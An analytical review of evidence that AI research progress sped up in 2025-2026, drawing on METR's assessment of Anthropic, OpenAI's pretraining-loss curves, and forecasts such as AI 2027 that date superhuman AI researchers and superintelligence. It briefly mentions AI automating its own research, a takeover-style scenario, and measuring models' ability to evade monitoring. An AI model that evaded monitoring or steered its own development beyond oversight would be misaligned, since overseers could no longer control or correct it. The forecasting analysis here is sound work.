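The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong reanalysis of METR's graph, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier trend at about 15.3 points a year. The table converts both rates, assuming that a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, as it does on Epoch AI's index.

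| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AECI points per year | 15.3 | 29 |
| Annual growth factor of effective compute | 10.5 | 87 |
| Doubling time of effective compute | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| Implied doubling time of time horizon | 7.9 months | 4.1 months |

Every row shows the same 1.9-fold acceleration, even though the annual growth factor becomes eight times as large. The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. METR's measured doubling times, seven months since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, are close to the ones in that row, though they cover different periods.

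The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is the better guide.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the 1.9 estimate too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with those companies misleading.

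Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument is much harder to make when unreleased models are included.

Readers can't check much of this. METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The benchmark estimate is therefore the part of the case outsiders can examine, and the conclusion that the pace of progress has about doubled rests partly on METR's judgment.

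### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Before the assessment, Anthropic had put AI's acceleration of its research just below the threshold in its safety policy. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further improvement.

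The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

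Only the acceleration that comes from AI counts toward Anthropic's threshold, so a doubled pace does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which alone would have made the pace 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well inside METR's interval. This comparison leaves out some help that AI tools gave before October 2025. Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "about twice" are therefore compatible, although Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

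### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's data concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

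In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

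In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10. At the new rate, the loss would take about five to six months to fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's next window, compared with roughly three years at the old rate.

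Most of that factor of seven comes from comparing 2026 with a period that was mostly a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's losses barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Improvement had been rapid before that, with the loss falling by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in about a year or less, but the rate in 2026 is fast even by that standard.

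The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen data is small.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The contrast is smaller because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The two companies measure loss on different data, so one can compare the shapes of the curves but not the levels.

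### Three scales for one year

| Measure | Models | Period compared with the earlier trend | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | since February 2026 | 7.1 (4 to 10 across fits) |
| AECI | Anthropic | since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.1 to 2.9 across analyses) |
| AECI | all developers | since October 2025 | 1.4 |
| ECI and METR's own index | as METR reads them | around early 2026 | no break |

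Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different companies over slightly different months, but more comes from using different scales. A speed-up factor stays the same across two scales only if equal steps on one always correspond to equal steps on the other. ECI points, the logarithm of effective compute and the logarithm of the time horizon roughly meet this condition, so a speed-up factor of 1.9 on one is about 1.9 on the others. The match is imperfect, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equally hard to achieve, as Fithian found.

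Loss does not meet the condition at all. Scaling laws usually describe it as

L = E + B × C^(−a),

where C is effective compute for pretraining, E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and a and B are constants. Steady exponential growth in C then produces a loss that falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor. The growth rate of C is

(rate at which L falls) / (a × (L − E)).

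A forecaster therefore needs the floor and the exponent for OpenAI's own code to turn OpenAI's losses into effective compute, but OpenAI has published neither. The exponent cancels in the ratio of the two growth rates. Suppose that the loss averaged 0.90 before the break and 0.83 after it. With a floor of zero, effective compute for pretraining grew 7.7 times as fast after the break, and with a floor of 0.6 it grew 9.3 times as fast, so the acceleration on this scale is even larger than seven.

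A ratio that large is believable only if growth was slow before. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing 10-fold a year, growing 7.7 times as fast would mean growing 50-million-fold a year. If it had been growing 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 23-fold a year, which is high but possible. The calculation also assumes that one scaling law held throughout, but a new architecture or better data could change the constants.

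Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures behind this argument.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
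| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, that gain is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss for models with downloadable weights. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for such models (95% interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

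The factors in the table are easier to reconcile if pretraining contributed little to progress before 2026. If it supplied 10% of the gains on an index before then, and progress from pretraining later became seven times as fast while other progress continued at the same rate, the index would rise 0.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 times as fast. If pretraining had supplied half the gains, as in Ivanov's data, the index would rise four times as fast. Mowshowitz's reading that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training supports a share closer to 10%.

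That explains only part of it, because lower loss normally raises the index. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that ratio, OpenAI's fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, almost twice Anthropic's recent pace, and neither index in the last row shows a rise close to that. One pair of models is a poor basis for the ratio, but the gap between the predicted and actual rise is large.

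METR addressed this puzzle in a research note on December 5. It had expected a break in the loss to appear in the capability indices too, but neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, shows a break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR suggests in the note that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by using them better, even if its loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in that respect at first and mainly in pretraining later, which would produce a break in the loss but not in the indices. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

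Another possible reason is that outsiders measured the wrong models. Kinniment and colleagues, whose November 20 update includes METR's methods for MCI, evaluated public models, but companies keep their strongest models internal for months. It is Anthropic's internal models that make a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump.

The choice of measure also affects policy. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan objects that developers can change the measured loss by altering the training set-up or test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan favours using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up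 AI research. The last of these is the most useful to forecasters and the hardest to measure.

### Explanations that need little help from AI

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, citing a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the model known internally as Spud brought two years of research to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, so it also had spare computing power once it solved the problem. Large training runs take three or four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis that others must beat.

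If gw is right, a fair measure of the pace averages the burst with the plateau before it. The loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a model at 0.76 about three and a half years later, or 0.043 a year. That is twice, rather than seven times, the rate that Cotra and Denain found for the earlier period. It would also be a mistake to extend the line after February 2026 for long, because OpenAI can use up two years of delayed work only once.

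The jump in Anthropic's scores that needs explaining came with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Opus. A larger model takes more compute to train, so scores could return to a slower pace once training compute is back on its trend. The article also notes that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

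After only a year, a one-time jump in scores is hard to tell apart from a faster pace of progress. If scores used to rise 15 points a year, a single jump of 14 points and a permanent rise to 29 points a year both produce a gain of 29 points after one year. After two years, the total gain is 44 points with the jump and 58 with the faster pace. A forecaster who mistakes the jump for a faster pace will overestimate the two-year gain by 14 points, almost a year of progress at the old pace, and the error will keep growing.

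dprkay tried a combination of the two. A one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's graph quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, it is 1.69 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but not against a jump with some acceleration, and the error bars are wide enough for dprkay to list pure noise as a possibility. Without the Mythos models, the trend for the Opus models is steeper still, at almost 35 points a year. That may be partly catching up, as Anthropic can now use the larger models to train the smaller ones.

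Larger training runs cannot easily account for all of this. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. xAI's Grok-3 had already used more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Mythos Preview may be an exception, since the statement covers only most of the models. The same article describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with a much lower loss and a clearly higher score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Scores therefore had not flattened after the jump.

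Reinforcement learning is a third possible explanation, and it also accompanied an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models worked best. Developers train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, and these models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The acceleration on the other three began in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to have caused it.

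nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that Anthropic has now had the same speed-up a year late. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its own trend became about twice as steep, and since OpenAI led the field, so did the trend for the best models. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it too became about twice as steep. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research. On this account, Anthropic's doubled pace is no sign of another doubling to come.

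This fits the lower estimate for all developers, since other companies had already sped up during the baseline period. It also agrees with METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It fits Anthropic's earlier models less well, because Anthropic was already benefiting from reinforcement learning well before its trend changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored seven points higher than its predecessor at almost the same loss. nostalgebraist could answer that Anthropic didn't use reinforcement learning on a large scale until later, but Anthropic's redactions make this impossible to check.

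### AI's share

METR's 80% is a subjective estimate for October 2026. The strongest argument for it rules out faster growth in training compute, which leaves better research as the main explanation. But people can improve research too. dprkay counts 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR. One named hiring as the biggest factor, another named it as one of the two biggest, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

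The timing is evidence against attributing a large share of the speed-up to AI. The trend changed in October 2025, before anyone had used Claude Opus 4.5 for long, and a better research tool takes time to affect the models that researchers build with it. METR accepts this argument for late 2025. But if AI now accounts for a large share and scores have risen along one straight line since the change, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the others faded, which would be a coincidence. In dprkay's preferred account, which avoids this coincidence, the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, as AI's help added to the earlier gains. The scores are too noisy to show whether the pace changed in this way.

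Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index was still rising at a steady rate, and people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation. However, in an interview published on November 29, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the latest gains.

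The two statements can both be true. DeepMind's situation may have changed within weeks, or AI's help may be keeping the index on its previous trend as improvements become harder to find. The October finding deserves more weight because it refers to an index, while the interview gave no figure for the speed-up. The finding is also a reason not to infer faster progress from the share of code that AI writes. Companies can also differ. If Anthropic's staff use AI more effectively, its progress could have doubled in speed while DeepMind's did not.

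### Which bottleneck views survive

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses METR's assessment to test the loop in which AI improves AI. The loop has three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. An acceleration can come from any of them, so METR's result must raise Davidson's estimate of the strength of at least one stage, unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up.

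The largest revision is to the first stage. AI's contribution to research labour grew much faster than Davidson expected over a period when capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

For the second stage, the evidence counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. Progress sped up even though growth in training compute did not. For AI alone to have made progress 1.72 times as fast, algorithms must have improved 2.1 times as fast if they supply two-thirds of progress, or 2.4 times as fast if they supply half. Both figures are slightly above the ceiling of 2 for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights, and far above the ceiling for an elasticity near zero.

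METR's result is compatible with an elasticity of 0.7, which caps the speed-up in research at a factor of five. Davidson finds such moderate views more plausible than the extreme one and regards them as untested, because research has not yet sped up enough to reach the cap. Even a cap of two is possible if the true value is at the low end of METR's range. If total progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research needs to be only about 1.4 times as fast.

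The evidence also leaves open whether algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs. Anthropic's training compute kept growing during the acceleration, so its researchers could still find methods that work only at new scales. If a company had to stop adding chips, that source of progress might end. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against this worry, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Money could also be a bottleneck. dprkay notes that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers used $7,500 of tokens a day in August, about double the amount five weeks earlier, and that even if the true cost is a tenth of this, only a few more doublings are affordable.

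Davidson thinks the third stage is a little stronger, because part of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise this stage more, because if labour grew little and progress still doubled, a given amount of research effort must have produced more than before.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but remains uncertain. Anthropic's staff polls are similarly inconclusive. The productivity figure staff reported rose from about 4 in April to about 12 in October. If AECI rose about 15 points in those six months, reported productivity grew by about 8% per point. That is about enough to meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if r is 1.89, but well short of the 15% required if r is 1. The polls also probably overstate the true gain.

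## How forecasting models use speed-up factors, and how they have fared

Some forecasting models turn speed-up factors into dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

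### From a multiplier to a date

The calculation is in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder, which they assume arrives in March 2027. This AI does research coding 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, with 30 copies for every human researcher. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. The last is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over human experts at every cognitive task.

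For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI and with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide that time by a "progress multiplier", which rises along the way. Despite its name, the multiplier is a research speed-up, not a progress speed-up.

| Milestone | Multiplier on arrival | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
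|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The last column comes from a short formula. Let H be the human-only time, a the multiplier at the start of the gap and b the multiplier at the end. If the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the research completed, then

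calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the first gap, H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The calendar time is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.609, or 0.40 years, which is just under five months. The first half of the research takes 3.3 months and the second half takes 1.5. Dividing four years by 15, the average of the two multipliers, gives 3.2 months. This is too low because the company spends more of its time at the lower multipliers.

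Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives about 0.3 years for this gap because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's job. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated 0.55 years. The three gaps total 118 years of human research, which the formula reduces to about ten months. The simulated median is about a year, but the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

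### Where the multipliers came from

For the first multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast while experiments take as long to run as before. A company could then give all its computing power to its most urgent project, because the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished. They guess that this makes research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Smaller experiments and less waste each multiply the speed by a further 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Blind spots shared by identical copies might reduce the speed by up to a fifth. Multiplying these estimates gives 5.8, and they settled on 5.

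The multiplier of 25 rests mainly on small surveys. Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this leaves them 22% of the 30-fold gain, a factor of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes another factor of 3, and making all of them as good as the best contributes a factor of 2.5. Loss of diversity then roughly halves the product, to 26. A separate survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies led to an estimate of 24.

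The factor of 7 would have been about 14 without one adjustment. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median estimate was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% before extrapolating, because research at leading companies uses more compute.

The last two multipliers are extrapolated from differences between people to levels beyond the human range. In the survey of eight researchers that Davidson also cites, the median respondent thought research would be 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the judgement of the company's best employee instead of its median one. Going two such steps above the best human multiplies the speed by 3.25², or about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A similar extrapolation, reduced for diminishing returns, raises it to 2,000.

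The human-only times are just as uncertain. The 19 years come from assuming that people would need 10 years of research to reach an AI equal to the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach one equal to the best, which increases total research by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as wide, so research must grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to 34, which takes 19 years. If the step from the median researcher to the best took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years, and the calendar time would rise from 0.3 years to 0.9.

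### Objections to the multipliers

Multiplying many uncertain gains also multiplies their errors. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They rejected this as too high and acknowledged that it was a reason to lower the 5 that the same method had produced, but they kept the 5. Their survey suggests the same problem. The five people from AI companies estimated several separate gains that multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5. Gains can overlap, since two ways of saving compute may save some of the same compute.

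The short forecast depends on the largest multipliers, which have the least supporting evidence. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after the second milestone, the last two gaps would take 4.6 years instead of less than six months.

Speed-ups before the first milestone also change the forecast date by more than readers may realize. Suppose a superhuman coder is five years away at today's pace, and AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast. If that speed-up rises exponentially to 5 by then, the formula cuts the wait to 2.6 years. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up, the wait is 3.2 years. A forecaster who simply extends a capability trend would leave out this shift of about two years, while a model's headline date can include it with no mention of it.

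In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal argued that a forecasting model should also reproduce the past. A simple exponential can fail this test. In the example above, the speed-up falls below 1 about four months back, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* puts the speed-up at about 1.1 compared with essentially no AI help. With a speed-up that small, AI could have changed the historical trend only slightly. This answers the objection about the past but leaves open the concern about the years before the first milestone.

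Kokotajlo and Lifland also address the argument from Amdahl's law that if AI can't speed up a task taking 10% of researchers' time, the overall gain is at most tenfold. They reply that better-chosen experiments each produce more progress, even if they take as long to run as before. This is a good reply to the claim of a fixed cap, but it requires AI to choose experiments much better than people do, and they assume that there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement.

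### Replacing multipliers with equations

In December 2025 the group replaced its fixed multipliers with the AI Futures Model, which calculates the speed-up at each date. Its central quantity is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In simplified form, with S for software efficiency, X for the rate at which the company completes experiments and T for its average research taste,

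research effort = T × X

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × research effort.

The rate X depends on coding labour, including AI's, and on experiment compute, so faster coding helps less as chips become scarce. The last equation is the earlier growth equation with λ equal to 1. An AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute, so better software improves the AI's taste, which in turn speeds up software progress.

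AI replaces only the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so its effect starts small. Suppose five researchers have taste scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which average 4. An AI with a score of 3 replaces the weakest two and raises the average to 4.6, a gain of 15%. An AI with a score of 6 raises the average to 6.8, or 1.7 times the original. If AI coding also lets the company complete experiments 1.5 times as fast, research effort is 2.55 times as high. Progress is then about twice as fast if algorithms supply two-thirds of it.

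The new model initially predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it used smaller speed-ups before that milestone. It also made the explosion uncertain. In some runs AI reaches superintelligence within months of automating research, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

### The forecasts during 2026

Early results suggested that even *AI 2027* had overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The gain from AI assistance was only 17% of what the group had predicted for that date. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would become 32, and the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027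 and mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

The group's forecasts for the Automated Coder nevertheless moved earlier. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now assumed that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that full coding automation requires a horizon of one year of work instead of three. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

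Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. It extrapolates the gain, defined as the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they would take about 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

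In the same update, the three forecasters gave overall medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that three ways of setting the requirement for full coding automation gave similar dates. But comparing those dates didn't test the model's estimate of how much AI would speed up overall progress in the meantime, and that estimate soon proved wrong.

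### The November miss

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with the forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The figure also put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

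They stress that this is a much bigger change than a labour speed-up of 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, producing this change takes a labour speed-up of about 3.7.

All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their estimates come from several simple extrapolations and from the old model's runs that match METR's findings.

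| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported speed-up grows exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
| The gain per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

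Several of the dates depend on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic's staff report, so they are less independent than they look. An error in the evidence from that one company would move most of them together. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's date moved later, because this implied slower growth in the speed-up than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

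Keeping only the matching runs also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose, using invented percentages, that METR would have estimated about 1.7 in 90% of cases where the true speed-up was at least that high, and in 20% of cases where it was lower. A forecaster who had put the chance of a speed-up that high at 4% should then have raised it only to 16%. Accepting 1.7 outright therefore means concluding that the model was wrong, which makes the model's date of February 2027 hard to trust.

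Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. In the typical run that reached 1.7, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The group also infers that recent ECI points have each added more to the research speed-up than earlier ones did. The model may therefore have underestimated AI's judgement, its help with coding before full automation, or both.

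### Doubts about the new dates

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) contains the most detailed objection to the revision. METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because more productive researchers can make better use of extra chips. In Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast even without help from AI. Staff would then have to work 2.7 times as fast, instead of 4.7, for progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

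Tadepalli also tests the large labour speed-ups by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made researchers 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of staff. From these answers, Tadepalli calculates a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and a progress speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12.

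Asking this is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them weigh AI against something else they need. But OpenAI's researchers compared the company's newest AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They may also have found it hard to imagine working with far fewer colleagues or chips. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher than 1.12.

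A forecast could correctly date the superhuman AI researcher and still be wrong about when AI surpasses experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress in AI research, and other fields may lack the data that AI needs to learn them. Davidson likewise considers METR's findings stronger evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated than that an intelligence explosion would follow.

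Other forecasters are also more cautious about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Naam finds that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario, at 80% reliability, are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings. The scenario can therefore overestimate the length of tasks AI completes while underestimating how much AI speeds up research. The comparison of research speed-ups is more relevant to the scenario's multipliers, but it depends on a subjective estimate of AI's share.

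### A survey on threefold acceleration

In their 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for probabilities directly, without a shared model. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and the superforecasters had excellent records in general forecasting. METR asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

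| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed when they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. They disagreed more when they assumed that an expert panel had concluded that AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Both groups expected any acceleration to come from improvements after the main training run rather than from faster growth in physical compute.

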